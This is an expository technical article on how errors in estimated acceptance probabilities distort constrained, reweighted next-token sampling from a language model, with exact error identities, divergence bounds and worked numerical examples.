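# How errors in estimated acceptance probabilities distort a reweighted next-token distribution

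## The reweighting rule and where its estimates come from

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model uses the prefix (the prompt plus the tokens generated so far) to compute a next-token distribution, which assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. A program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the prefix, and repeats the process until the text ends.

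Many applications can use only some of the texts a language model generates. A web service needs valid JSON, a translation has to be formal, and a proof has to be valid. In each case, the finished text either passes or fails, and this is judged long after the model has chosen its early tokens. One way to meet such a requirement is to draw complete texts until one passes. This gives exactly the right distribution, but it takes 1/V0 draws on average, where V0, the acceptance rate, is the probability that a text written from the prompt passes.

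The alternative is to shift every next-token distribution towards tokens after which the finished text is likely to be accepted. A simple rule does this exactly if we know the probability of acceptance after each candidate token. We can know these probabilities only in small problems, so in practice people use estimates, and errors in the estimates cause errors in the distribution of tokens and texts.

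### Deriving the rule

The base model is the model before any adjustment. It gives token a the probability p(a|s) after prefix s, and sa is the prefix with that token appended. The acceptance probability V(s) is the probability that the finished text is acceptable if the base model continues from s. Its value at the prompt is V0, and its value for a finished text is 1 if the text is acceptable and 0 if it is not.

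Now suppose that the text will turn out acceptable. How likely is a as the next token? By Bayes' rule, the answer is the probability of a, times the probability of acceptance given a, divided by the probability of acceptance before the choice:

p*(a|s) = p(a|s) · V(sa) / V(s)

The distribution p* is the true conditional distribution given acceptance. A token gains probability if it raises the chance of acceptance above V(s) and loses probability if it lowers that chance. Over a whole text, the reweighting ratios multiply, and the V in each numerator cancels with the denominator of the next step. An acceptable text therefore has its base probability divided by V0, and an unacceptable text has probability zero. Acceptable texts keep the relative probabilities they had under the base distribution.

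Meng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle*, give the rule in this ratio form and show that no other set of next-token distributions produces the same p*. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, identify the rule as a Doob transform, a standard way to condition a random process on a future event.

Take a model that writes texts of two tokens, each either "red" or "blue", and call a text acceptable when the two colours differ. The base model starts with red with probability 0.6. After red it writes blue with probability 0.1, and after blue it writes red with probability 0.6. Those last two numbers are the acceptance probabilities, V(red) = 0.1 and V(blue) = 0.6, so V0 = 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.30. The rule gives

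p*(red) = 0.6 × 0.1 / 0.30 = 0.2 and p*(blue) = 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.30 = 0.8.

The base model is more likely to open with red than blue, but under the true conditional, blue is four times as likely as red. The base probabilities of the whole texts confirm this ratio, with 0.06 for "red blue" and 0.24 for "blue red".

A mirror rule gives the probability of the next token conditioned on an unacceptable outcome, p(a|s) · (1 − V(sa)) / (1 − V(s)). In the example, this makes red the first token with probability 0.6 × 0.9 / 0.7, about 0.77. Meng and colleagues have a more general formula, in which a chosen share r of the output is acceptable. Setting r to 1 gives the first rule, setting it to 0 gives the mirror rule, and setting it to V0 gives back the base model. The same error can affect the first rule and the mirror rule very differently. If V(sa) is 0.99 and the estimate is 0.98, the token's weight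 falls by about 1% under the first rule but doubles under the mirror rule.

### Renormalising

The exact probabilities sum to 1 because V(s) is the average of V(sa) over next tokens drawn from the base model. Estimates, written V̂, come with no such guarantee. Suppose that the estimate for red is 0.2, twice the true value, while those for blue and for the prompt are correct. The ratio formula then gives red 0.4 and blue 0.8, which add up to 1.2. Practitioners therefore divide by the sum, and what they sample from is the induced distribution q:

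q(a|s) = p(a|s) V̂(sa) / Σ_b p(b|s) V̂(sb)

Here q(red) is 1/3 where it should be 0.2.

The estimate at the current prefix, V̂(s), cancels. If the estimate at the prompt had been 0.5, the two products would have been 0.24 and 0.48, and dividing by their sum would still have given red 1/3. Any other factor common to all the candidates also cancels, so estimates of 0.05 for red and 0.30 for blue, each half the true value, give exactly the right distribution. Nie and colleagues therefore require estimators in their software to return a separate value for each candidate token, since a single value for the whole step would leave the distribution uncorrected.

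The cancellation holds only within a step, though. V̂(red) plays no part in choosing the second token after red, but it was one of the candidates' values at the first step, where it helped to decide how often a text begins with red at all. (Estimates that do satisfy the averaging identity have a property called consistency, which matters a good deal over many tokens.)

*FUDGE* (Future Discriminators for Generation; Yang and Klein, 2021) was an early use of the renormalised rule with language models. It writes the rule as p*(a|s) ∝ p(a|s) V(sa), which leaves out V(s). A small classifier supplies V̂(sa) for each candidate, and the program multiplies this by the base probability, then rescales the products to sum to 1. The classifier predicts whether the completed text will have the desired attribute, not whether the prefix already has it. In one task, the program had to complete a rhyming couplet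 whose first line ended in "fear". Seven syllables into a ten-syllable line, it could have written "clear" immediately, but it wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth syllable.

### Rollouts, classifiers and partial checks

V is estimated because computing it exactly can be intractable. Nie and colleagues prove that the exact computation is #P-hard for a general context-free grammar, the kind of rule system that defines most programming languages. This places it in a class of counting problems for which nobody has an efficient algorithm. It is #P-hard even when the base model ignores the prefix and draws every token from one fixed distribution.

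The most direct way to estimate the acceptance probability after a candidate token is to have the base model finish the text n times from that token and take the fraction of acceptable completions. This estimate is right on average, but it takes a lot of computation because every candidate at every step needs its own batch of rollouts. Rollouts are therefore often used to check a faster estimate. In *Beyond Entropy*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) wanted to use the ratio p*(a|s)/p(a|s) as a training signal for mathematical reasoning. They approximated it by the ratio between a model's token probabilities with and without the reference answer in the prompt. To test the approximation, they found the first token in each solution where it fell below a threshold and ran 16 rollouts from there. About 57% of the rollouts ended correctly with the threshold at 1, and about 48% with the threshold at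 0.1. The drop is in the right direction but far too small, because V(s) cannot exceed 1, so a true ratio of 0.1 would put the acceptance probability after that token at 10% or less.

Training a classifier allows one set of rollouts to be used for many later estimates. The training data are complete sampled texts, each judged yes or no, and every prefix gets the label of its whole text. The classifier can learn probabilities from these labels because many training texts pass through similar prefixes, and at a prefix s a fraction V(s) of the labels are yes. If the classifier answers v there, its expected cross-entropy loss is −V(s) ln v − (1 − V(s)) ln(1 − v), which is smallest at v = V(s). Expected squared error is smallest there too. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, fit their estimates by squared error and list three reasons a real classifier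 misses that minimum: a model class that cannot represent V, imperfect optimisation, and too few samples.

The argument also assumes that the training texts come from the base model. Yang and Klein met this condition for couplets, where they trained on 10 million samples from GPT-2 Medium, their base model. For formal translation, however, they trained on an outside collection of formal and informal sentences, so their classifier estimates how often texts in that collection turn out formal. Meng and colleagues object that the two factors in the product then belong to different distributions. This objection is correct for the translation task but does not apply to the couplets. Meng and colleagues trained their own classifier entirely on base-model samples.

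Even with the right samples, a small classifier has to treat some different prefixes as the same. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains its classifier on 1,000 completions per grammar and gives it only the candidate token and the internal state of the parser and lexer, the programs that track where a text stands in the grammar. Two prefixes that leave the parser and lexer in the same state get the same estimate for a given token, even if the base model would continue them quite differently. The couplet predictor in *FUDGE* has another source of error because it multiplies separate predictions for metre, rhyme and sentence ending, and the product equals the joint probability only if the three are independent.

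The source that takes the least computation is a check on the partial text, which requires no learning. Software that forces a model to obey a grammar usually blocks every token after which no valid completion exists and rescales the probabilities of the rest. This sets V̂ to 1 for each allowed token and to 0 for each blocked one. *GrammarRL* (2026) points out that such a mask depends only on whether a valid completion exists, not on how probable the valid completions are. Nie and colleagues show that the mask is exact at a step only if V has the same value for all allowed tokens.

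An example that Özgü and colleagues adapt from earlier work shows how wrong the mask can be. The base model writes five binary digits uniformly at random, and the grammar accepts 00000 and every string that begins with 1. Each of these 17 strings should therefore have probability 1/17. The mask allows both opening digits, so each keeps its probability of 1/2. After a 0, the mask forces four more zeros, so 00000 comes out half the time. The true acceptance probability is 1/16 after an opening 0 and 1 after an opening 1, but the mask treats both as 1.

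Some checks are weaker still, because they only look for violations in the text so far. Suppose a text must consist of exactly four balanced brackets. The prefix "(((" passes such a check, but it can't be completed because three brackets are open and only one more can be added.

### Measuring the error

Two distances between distributions are standard. The KL divergence of P from Q is the expected log-ratio under P,

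KL(P‖Q) = Σ_x P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero only if P and Q agree, and infinite if Q gives zero to something that P can produce. The order of the arguments matters. Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event, which equals half the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)|. It runs from 0 to 1. For the first token of the colour example, with red overestimated at 0.2, the total variation distance is 0.13 and KL(p*‖q) is 0.044 nats.

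KL has the advantage of splitting over tokens. The probability of a text is a product, so the log-ratio of two text probabilities is a sum, and the divergence between whole-text distributions becomes

KL(p*‖q) = the expected sum, over the steps of a text drawn from p*, of KL(p*(·|s)‖q(·|s)).

By the chain rule, an error at a prefix that p* seldom reaches contributes little to the total divergence. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) uses the same rule to reduce sampling noise. Its estimator samples a text, then computes the exact divergence between the two next-token distributions at each prefix, summing over the whole vocabulary.

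KL also gives a reason to want p*. Among all distributions that produce only acceptable texts, p* has the smallest divergence from the base model, KL(p*‖p) = −ln V0, or 1.2 nats in the colour example. Meng and colleagues reach the correct solution, but they state this property with the arguments reversed. That cannot be what they need, because the reversed divergence is infinite for every candidate if the base model can write any unacceptable text.

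### Three kinds of damage

An error in V̂ can give acceptable texts the wrong proportions. For example, the string 00000 gets probability 1/2 instead of 1/17, and red gets 1/3 instead of 0.2. Every output may still pass the test, in which case counting failures won't reveal the error. The KL divergence stays finite in both directions.

It can also put weight on texts that can no longer become acceptable, when V(sa) is zero but V̂(sa) is not. Suppose that "red red" has a true value of 0 but an estimate of 0.05, and that "red blue" is correctly estimated at 1. If the base model gives a second red probability 0.9 after a first red, the reweighted distribution gives it 0.045/0.145, or 31%. In the couplet task, 44% of the lines that Yang and Klein generated passed the rule-based checker. Every line drawn from the true conditional distribution would pass, so the total variation distance from it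 was at least 0.56 on average, regardless of how the passing lines were distributed.

Finally, if V̂(sa) is zero while V(sa) is positive, q can never produce the acceptable texts that begin with sa. Sixteen rollouts from "red" all fail with probability 0.9^16, about 19%, and q then never produces "red blue", which has probability 1/5 under the true conditional distribution. *FUDGE* can also exclude acceptable texts because, to save time, it scores only the 200 tokens that the base model ranks highest.

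KL(p*‖q) is infinite after such a loss, even if the missing text was very rare. Dead ends increase it much less. The 31% error after a first red adds 0.37 nats at that prefix but contributes only 0.07 nats to the total, because the chain rule weights it by the probability that p* starts with red, which is one fifth. In the other order, KL(q‖p*), the dead end makes the divergence infinite, and losing "red blue" altogether adds 0.22 nats.

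## Exact identities for the error in one token and in a whole text

In the colour example only one estimate was wrong, but real estimators get almost every prefix somewhat wrong, and the errors can offset one another or add up. Their combined effect on a single next-token distribution has a simple exact formula. Multiplying that formula over the tokens of a text shows which errors remain in the probability of the whole text.

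### One token

Write each estimate as the true acceptance probability times an error factor, V̂(sa) = e(sa) V(sa), so that e(sa) = 2 means an estimate of twice the true value. Assume for the moment that V̂ is zero wherever V is zero. The induced distribution is then

q(a|s) = p(a|s) V(sa) e(sa) / Σ_b p(b|s) V(sb) e(sb).

Now divide the top and the bottom by V(s). By the exact rule, each p(a|s) V(sa) / V(s) equals p*(a|s), which leaves

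q(a|s) = p*(a|s) e(sa) / E[e(sb)],

where E[e(sb)] is the average error factor over next tokens b drawn from the true conditional. A token becomes too likely if its error factor lies above this average and too unlikely if it lies below.

Here is an example with three candidate tokens, where V(s) is 0.4 and only the estimate for red is wrong.

| Token | Base p | True V | True conditional p* | Estimate V̂ | Error factor e | Induced q |
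|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 |
| blue | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.30 |
| green | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.30 |

The average error factor is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.25. Red's probability is therefore multiplied by 2/1.25 = 1.6, and the other two are multiplied by 1/1.25 = 0.8, even though their estimates are correct.

Suppose instead that the estimates are 0.20, 0.25 and 0.375. Now only red's estimate is correct and the other two are half their true values, but q is the same as before. Whether a token's probability comes out right depends on the ratios between the candidates' errors, not on the accuracy of its own estimate alone, because q(a|s)/q(b|s) equals p*(a|s)/p*(b|s) times e(sa)/e(sb).

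This is also why a shared error cancels, however large it is. Rohatgi and colleagues have an experiment in which a model must write 32 tokens without using the letter "e". They give each prefix that has avoided the letter so far the estimate α^(number of tokens left), and they try five values of α between 0.1 and 0.5. The estimate at the prompt then ranges from 10^−32 to about 2 × 10^−10, but the reweighting rule produces the same q for all five. (They vary α because they are also testing a sampler that can delete tokens, and that sampler does react to it.)

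The identity also gives the change in the average of any quantity f that depends on the next token. The average under q minus the average under p* is Cov(f, e)/E[e], with the covariance taken under p*. An error that is uncorrelated with f does not change the average of f. If f is 1 for red and 0 otherwise, the covariance for the example in the table is 0.1875. Dividing by 1.25 gives 0.15, the amount by which red's probability under q exceeds its probability under p*.

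### The divergence at one step

For the KL divergence, put the identity into the definition. The ratio p*(a|s)/q(a|s) is E[e(sb)]/e(sa), so

KL(p*(·|s)‖q(·|s)) = ln E[e(sb)] − E[ln e(sb)].

This is the log of an average minus the average of the log. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every token with nonzero probability under p* has the same error factor. In the example it is ln 1.25 − 0.25 ln 2, or 0.050 nats.

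*Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) gives the same formula in more general notation. It multiplies each probability in any starting distribution by exp(λ × score) and rescales. The divergence of the original distribution from the result is the log of the normalising constant minus λ times the average score. Setting the original distribution to p*, the score to ln e and λ to 1 gives the formula above.

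When the errors are small, a Taylor expansion simplifies this. If ln e has mean m and variance v under p*, then ln E[e] is m + v/2 plus smaller terms, and subtracting m leaves

KL(p*(·|s)‖q(·|s)) ≈ ½ Var(ln e(sb)).

*Learning from samples* (2025) proves this expansion for the divergence in the opposite order, which has the same leading term. In the example, that divergence is 0.054 nats, and half the variance is 0.045.

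The approximation is good for small errors but unreliable for large ones. The next table varies the factor by which red's estimate is off relative to blue and green.

| Red's relative error factor | Exact KL(p*‖q), nats | Half the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.00087 | 0.00085 |
| 2 | 0.050 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 1/10 | 0.32 | 0.50 |

The distortion from a small error grows with the square of the error on the log scale, so a 10% error causes less than a fiftieth as much distortion as a factor-of-two error. A tenfold overestimate and a tenfold underestimate have the same variance, but the overestimate causes nearly twice as much distortion here.

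The asymmetry comes from what happens to the variance on the way from p* to q. As λ runs from 0 to 1, the distribution proportional to p*(a|s) e(sa)^λ moves from one to the other. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* shows that the average score along such a path changes at a rate equal to its variance. Integrating gives an exact version of the approximation:

KL(p*(·|s)‖q(·|s)) = ∫₀¹ (1 − λ) Var_λ(ln e) dλ.

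If the variance stayed constant along the path, the integral would be half the variance. With a tenfold overestimate, red's probability rises from 0.25 through 0.5 to 0.77. The variance of a two-valued quantity is largest at 0.5, so it is higher along most of the path than at the start. With a tenfold underestimate, red's probability falls from 0.25 to 0.03, and the variance shrinks along the whole path.

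### Multiplying over a text

Over a whole text it is useful to put the estimate at the current prefix, V̂(s), back into the rule, because it then cancels against the estimate from the step before. Define the consistency ratio as the average estimate after one more token from the base model, divided by the estimate now:

B(s) = Σ_a p(a|s) V̂(sa) / V̂(s).

The induced distribution then takes the form of the exact rule with one extra division,

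q(a|s) = p(a|s) · V̂(sa)/V̂(s) · 1/B(s).

Take a text x of T tokens, with prefixes s₀ (the prompt), s₁ and so on up to s_T = x. In the product over all the tokens, every estimate between the prompt and the finished text appears once on top and once underneath. What remains is

q(x) = p(x) · V̂(x)/V̂(s₀) · 1/(B(s₀) B(s₁) ⋯ B(s_{T−1})).

Meng and colleagues derive this product in an appendix, with B as the normalising term of each step. (The line after it, where they expand the KL divergence, inverts some of the ratios, but the product itself is correct.) The true conditional gives x the probability p(x) V(x)/V(s₀). For an acceptable text, dividing one by the other and taking logs yields

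ln(q(x)/p*(x)) = ln e(x) − ln e(s₀) − Σ_{t<T} ln B(s_t).

The error factors at the intermediate prefixes have disappeared from this formula, but they still have an effect, because they also determine B. Writing each V̂ in the definition of B as e times V gives

B(s) = E[e(sb)] / e(s),

with the average again under p*. The consistency ratio therefore compares the error factor at a prefix with the average error factor one token later. When the two agree, B(s) is 1 and the step adds nothing to the sum.

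The grammar mask on five binary digits sets every allowed estimate to 1, while the true acceptance probability at the prompt is 17/32, so e(s₀) is 32/17. Along the string 00000, the error factor is 16 after the first zero, then 8, 4, 2 and finally 1. The intermediate values don't appear in the formula for the whole text, but each of the four halvings makes B equal to 1/2 and so adds ln 2 to the log-ratio. The total is 4 ln 2 − ln(32/17) = ln 8.5, which agrees with the probabilities, since the mask gives 00000 a probability of 1/2 and the correct value is 1/17. A string that begins with 1 never meets a blocked token, so B is 1 at every step and the string's probability is too low by the factor 17/32.

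A single wrong estimate between the prompt and the end affects two consistency ratios. In the two-colour example, the estimate for red was 0.2 instead of 0.1 and everything else was correct. The average estimate after the prompt was 0.36, while the prompt's own estimate was 0.30, so B(prompt) = 1.2. After red, the average estimate was 0.1, while red's own estimate was 0.2, so B(red) = 0.5. Both ratios affect the text "red blue", so its probability is multiplied by 1/(1.2 × 0.5) = 5/3 and rises from 0.2 to 1/3. Only B(prompt) affects "blue red", so its probability is multiplied by 1/1.2 and falls from 0.8 to 2/3.

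Sometimes the consistency ratio B(s) is exactly the factor that the sampler should have applied one step earlier. Rohatgi and colleagues construct an estimate that lags one token behind, V̂(sa) = V(s). All the candidates after s then have the same estimate, which cancels, so q is the base model. B(s) is V(s) divided by the acceptance probability one token before, which is how much the exact rule would have reweighted the last token of s. This is also why some samplers use B(s) as a correction weight.

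Unlike the error factors, B(s) can be computed without knowing V. It takes only the base probabilities and the estimates. Averaging the text identity over texts drawn from p* gives

KL(p*‖q) = ln e(s₀) + E[Σ_{t<T} ln B(s_t)] − E[ln e(x)],

and if a program can check finished texts, the only unknown number in it is the acceptance rate V0, which enters through e(s₀). The average does need texts from p*. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, use an equivalent formula to evaluate samplers, with the log of the normalising constant (V0, for a pass-or-fail check) as the unknown. They bound that constant from below with ordinary samples and from above with the help of a single exact sample from the target distribution.

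### What consistency guarantees

Estimates are consistent when B(s) is 1 at every prefix, that is, when V̂(s) equals the average of V̂(sa) over next tokens a from the base model. Applying this equality repeatedly, to the end of the text, shows that V̂(s) is the average of V̂(x) over finished texts x that the base model writes from s. As Rohatgi and colleagues point out, this makes V̂ the exact value function of another final score, which gives each finished text x the score V̂(x). The sampler then draws exactly from the distribution proportional to p(x) V̂(x), so any error in its distribution comes from errors in that score.

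The colour example can be made consistent in this way without changing any probability in q. The estimate for red stays at 0.2, the estimate at the prompt rises to 0.36, and the finished text "red blue" gets a score of 2 instead of 1. The average after red is then 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and the average after the prompt is 0.36, so both match the estimates. The texts "red blue" and "blue red" have weights 0.06 × 2 = 0.12 and 0.24 × 1 = 0.24, so their probabilities are again 1/3 and 2/3. The distortion is as large as before, but it now comes from the final score instead of the consistency ratios.

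Consistent estimates can therefore be inaccurate. They can induce any distribution q over texts that the base model can write. If V̂(s) is the probability that a text drawn from q begins with s, divided by the same probability under p, the estimates are consistent and induce q. Rohatgi and colleagues describe estimators of this form, in which a second trained language model supplies the numerator, and call them implicit value functions. A simpler example is an estimate of 1 for every prefix and every finished text, acceptable or not, which is consistent and leaves the base model unchanged.

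What consistency does provide is a limit on where errors can come from. With every B(s) equal to 1, the text identity shrinks to

ln(q(x)/p*(x)) = ln e(x) − ln e(s₀).

The error has two terms when consistency holds, however long the text is. Without consistency, there is an additional term for every token, and those terms can all have the same sign. This is why the bounds on the divergence differ between the two cases.

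If the estimates are consistent and the final check is exact, every estimate is correct. The values one token before the end are averages of the final values, the values one token earlier are averages of those, and so on back to the prompt. *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature* (2026) proves a result of this kind for a more general problem with graded scores and an adjustable temperature, where one backward sweep over the prefixes determines all the values uniquely. Its values are logarithms of sums of exponentials, so at a temperature that leaves the base probabilities unchanged, the exponentials of the values satisfy the averaging rule.

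Many applications have an exact final check, such as a JSON parser. With such a check, an error at an earlier prefix must show up as an inconsistency. If V̂(s) is wrong but the estimates for all continuations of s are right, then B(s) = 1/e(s).

Ordinary estimators need not be consistent. Rohatgi and colleagues make this point about value functions fitted by regression, where the model outputs a separate number for each prefix and no constraint relates the numbers. Rollouts have the same problem because the fraction of passes at s and the fractions after its candidate tokens come from separate batches, so they will rarely satisfy the averaging rule exactly.

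A training penalty can push the estimates towards consistency. Zhao and colleagues, who call the estimates twist functions, compare several losses, including one they label "twist consistency". It sums the squares of ln B(s) over the prefixes and adds the square of ln e(x) at the end, so it penalises the same terms that appear in the text identity. Meng and colleagues instead treat V̂(s) and the average after it as the probabilities of two biased coins and penalise the KL divergence between the coins. If the average is 0.4 and V̂(s) is 0.2, the penalty is 0.105. If they are 0.002 and 0.001, it is only 0.0004. Both pairs have B(s) = 2 and distort the probability of the text equally, so the KL penalty for the same distortion is much smaller when acceptance is rare.

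B(s) can, however, differ from 1 without distorting the next-token distribution. Suppose each estimate for a prefix of length t is the exact acceptance probability multiplied by a constant c_t, which can differ between lengths, while finished texts keep their exact values. The constants cancel within each step, so q is still p*, although B(s) is c_{t+1}/c_t. Zhao and colleagues accordingly define the optimal estimates only up to a constant for each length. In the text identity, the product of these ratios is the same for every text, and −ln e(s₀) offsets it.

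The harm comes from differences between texts. *Stein Guidance without Gradients* (2026), which deals with diffusion models (generators that work by many small random refinements), has a formula that shows this directly. In the notation used here, and with an exact final check, it is

p*(x)/q(x) = B(s₀) ⋯ B(s_{T−1}) / (the average of this product over texts drawn from q).

A text whose product equals the average has exactly the right probability. If the product varies a lot from text to text, q is far from p*. Multiplying the product by the same constant for every text does not change q.

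### Zeros

The identities need care when an estimate or a true value is zero. If V̂(sa) is zero while V(sa) is positive, the error factor is 0 and ln e(sa) is minus infinity, which makes KL(p*‖q) infinite and the variance approximation useless. If the tokens lost this way have total probability m under p* and the others share a common error factor, KL(q‖p*) at that step is −ln(1 − m). With m = 0.2, this gives the 0.22 nats for losing "red blue".

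A dead end with a positive estimate needs a separate term, because V̂/V would mean dividing by zero. Let d(s) be the share of q's next-token probability that goes to tokens with V(sa) = 0. The remaining tokens divide 1 − d(s) between them according to their error factors,

q(a|s) = (1 − d(s)) · p*(a|s) e(sa) / E[e(sb)],

and the divergence at the step becomes

KL(p*(·|s)‖q(·|s)) = ln E[e(sb)] − E[ln e(sb)] − ln(1 − d(s)).

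In the earlier example, 31% of the probability after "red" went to the dead end "red red". The estimate for "red blue" was correct, so the last term accounts for all 0.37 nats of the divergence. Dead ends add to the divergence even if the estimates for all other tokens are correct.

The text identity keeps the same form for every acceptable text that q can produce. The sum in B(s) includes all tokens, even dead ends, so it already accounts for the lost probability. Only the interpretation of B(s) changes. It is now E[e(sb)] divided by e(s)(1 − d(s)).

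If the estimates before an exact final check are too optimistic, the sampler can reach a dead end, where every possible next token has a value of 0. After "(((" in the four-bracket task, for example, both final values are 0, so B(s) is 0 and the rule would have to divide by zero. In their experiments with exact final values, Rohatgi and colleagues let the basic sampler restart from the prompt when this happens. Restarting divides the probability of every finished text by the probability that an attempt reaches the end. This removes the loss to dead ends but doesn't change the relative probabilities of acceptable texts, so any errors in them remain.

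## Upper bounds on the divergence and examples that test them

The exact formulas for the error require every error factor, and in practice nobody knows them all. At best, we can bound their size, for example by guaranteeing that every estimate is within 10% of the true acceptance probability. Given such a bound, how far q can be from p* depends on the length of the text and on whether the estimates are consistent.

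Suppose a text has T tokens and every error factor lies between 1/κ and κ. For estimates within about 10%, κ is 1.1. Suppose also that V̂ is zero wherever V is zero, so there are no dead ends.

### Bounds from the largest possible ratio

Meng and colleagues prove one bound for estimates in general and a much smaller one for consistent estimates:

KL(p*‖q) < (2T + 2) ln κ in general,

KL(p*‖q) < 2 ln κ if the estimates are consistent.

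Both follow from the text identity, which writes ln(p*(x)/q(x)) as ln e(s₀) − ln e(x) plus the sum of the T terms ln B(s_t). The two error factors contribute at most ln κ each. Each consistency ratio is an average error factor divided by another error factor, so it is at most κ², and its log is at most 2 ln κ. Adding everything up gives (2T + 2) ln κ. If the estimates are consistent, the T terms are zero and only 2 ln κ remains. (The lemmas do not depend on the reversed objective, KL(p‖q), from which Meng and colleagues derive p*.)

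The "+2" in the general bound is unnecessary. The estimate at the prompt cancels when the program renormalises, so its error has no effect. The sum ln e(s₀) + ln B(s₀) is the log of the average error factor after one token. Grouping the terms this way leaves T differences of at most 2 ln κ each, so KL(p*‖q) is at most 2T ln κ.

Rohatgi and colleagues bound the total variation distance instead. It is at most T√(2 ln κ) in general and at most √(2 ln κ) for consistent estimates. (They add a small term for a version of the sampler that draws its tokens by approximate rejection sampling, which is useful when there are too many candidates to list.)

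The proof replaces the next-token distributions of q with those of p*, one position at a time. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the two distributions over texts is at most the sum of the expected distances at each position. At each position, q(a|s)/p*(a|s) is at most κ², so the divergence is at most 2 ln κ, and Pinsker's inequality then bounds the total variation distance. If the estimates are consistent, q is the exact conditional distribution for a different final score, so the ratio bound and Pinsker's inequality can be applied to the whole text as if it were one token.

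Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation by √(KL/2). Rohatgi and colleagues list it in this form, but their proofs omit the division by 2. Restoring it improves the general bound to T√(ln κ). Summing the divergences first and then applying Pinsker's inequality once helps much more. The sum is at most 2T ln κ, so the bound becomes √(T ln κ), which grows with the square root of the length.

Even so, these bounds are of little use for texts of ordinary length, because total variation never exceeds 1 and the bounds soon do. For κ = 1.1, the bound T√(2 ln κ) first exceeds 1 at the third token, and √(T ln κ) at the eleventh.

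For the same κ, the bounds are much better for consistent estimates. Rohatgi and colleagues offer this as an explanation for earlier experiments in which implicit value functions, which are consistent by construction, gave better guidance than value functions fitted by regression. But the two kinds of value function may not have the same κ. An implicit value function multiplies one probability ratio per token, so if each ratio can be wrong by a factor δ, the estimate for a finished text can be wrong by δ^T. It is therefore hard to obtain a consistent estimator whose κ stays small for long texts.

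### A bound from the spread of the errors

These proofs all bound an average log-ratio by its largest possible value. A single token's log-ratio ln(p*/q) comes near 2 ln κ only if its error factor is 1/κ and nearly all the probability lies on tokens with error factor κ. Such a token is therefore rare, and a text made up entirely of such tokens is much rarer.

The integral formula for the divergence at one step gives a bound on the average itself. In this formula, KL(p*(·|s)‖q(·|s)) is the integral over λ from 0 to 1 of (1 − λ) times the variance of ln e. Let w be the log of the ratio between the largest and the smallest error factor among the candidates. Then ln e stays within an interval of width w, so its variance is at most w²/4 under any distribution. Since 1 − λ integrates to 1/2, the divergence at one step is at most w²/8.

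This is a case of Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result about bounded random variables. Neither Meng and colleagues nor Rohatgi and colleagues use it, but it improves the bounds of both. If all error factors lie between 1/κ and κ, then w is at most 2 ln κ. Adding over T tokens and applying Pinsker's inequality to the total gives

KL(p*‖q) ≤ T (ln κ)²/2,

total variation ≤ (√T/2) ln κ.

For consistent estimates, q(x) is proportional to p*(x) e(x), so the same argument applies to the whole text as a single step, and T drops out of both bounds. Both bounds also hold for KL(q‖p*), because p* is q reweighted by 1/e, and ln(1/e) has the same spread as ln e.

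The improvement is largest for accurate estimates, because the square of a small number is much smaller than the number itself. For very inaccurate estimates, with κ above e⁴ (about 55), the older bound 2T ln κ is smaller.

For a single token, the smallest possible bound on total variation follows from a result by Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*. They study samplers that multiply each token's probability by exp(λV̂), where V̂ estimates the probability that the response will be safe, with an error of at most η in either direction. This error changes the sampling distribution by a total variation distance of at most tanh(λη/2), and some distributions reach this bound. The reweighting rule multiplies by V̂ itself, which equals exp(ln V̂), so ln κ replaces λη and the bound becomes (κ − 1)/(κ + 1). The distance reaches this bound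 if tokens with a total probability of 1/(1 + κ) under p* have error factor κ and all others have 1/κ.

With κ = 1.1 this is 0.0476 and (ln κ)/2 is 0.0477, so the bound obtained through the KL divergence is only slightly looser for one token. Over many tokens it is much tighter. At 100 tokens the Hoeffding bound is 0.48, whereas adding up 100 distances of 0.0476 gives 4.8.

Einbinder and colleagues use their result to argue for a different rule, which blocks every token whose estimate is below a threshold and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. An error then changes the distribution only if it moves a token across the threshold, so for a token whose value is far from the threshold, only a large error matters. But even with exact values, the filter does not generally produce p*. In the colour example, where the two values are 0.1 and 0.6, a threshold of 0.05 leaves red's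 probability at 0.6 and a threshold of 0.2 removes red, whereas its true conditional probability is 0.2.

### A constant error of ten per cent

We can check how pessimistic the upper bound is with an example by Rohatgi and colleagues that is simple enough to calculate exactly. The base model writes T letters, each equally likely to be a, b or c, and a text is acceptable if it contains no c. After t letters without a c, the acceptance probability is (2/3)^(T−t). It is the same after a as after b, so p* gives a and b probability 1/2 each at every position.

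The estimates are exact except after a prefix that ends in a, where they are too high by a factor 1 + ε. With ε = 0.1, the probability of writing a is

q(a) = 1.1/2.1 = 0.524,

again at every position and independently of the earlier letters. The letter c still has an estimate of zero, so every text passes the check.

The divergence per token is ln 1.05 − ½ ln 1.1, or about 0.0011 nats. Under each distribution, all texts of the same length with the same number of a's are equally likely, so the total variation distance depends only on how that number is distributed. In 100 letters, p* produces 50 a's on average and q produces 52.4, both with a standard deviation of about 5, so the distributions overlap heavily and their distance is 0.19. In 1,000 letters, the averages are 500 and 524, but the standard deviation is only about 16, and the distance is 0.55. Someone guessing which distribution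 produced a single text could be right at most 59% of the time with 100 letters and 77% with 1,000.

The estimates in this example are inconsistent at every prefix without a c. They become consistent if they are instead 10% too high for every prefix that begins with a, 5% too high at the prompt, and correct for every prefix that begins with b. The bound κ = 1.1 still holds, but now only the first letter has the wrong probability. After an opening a, all later candidates share the same error, which cancels. The total variation distance is 0.024 for a text of any length.

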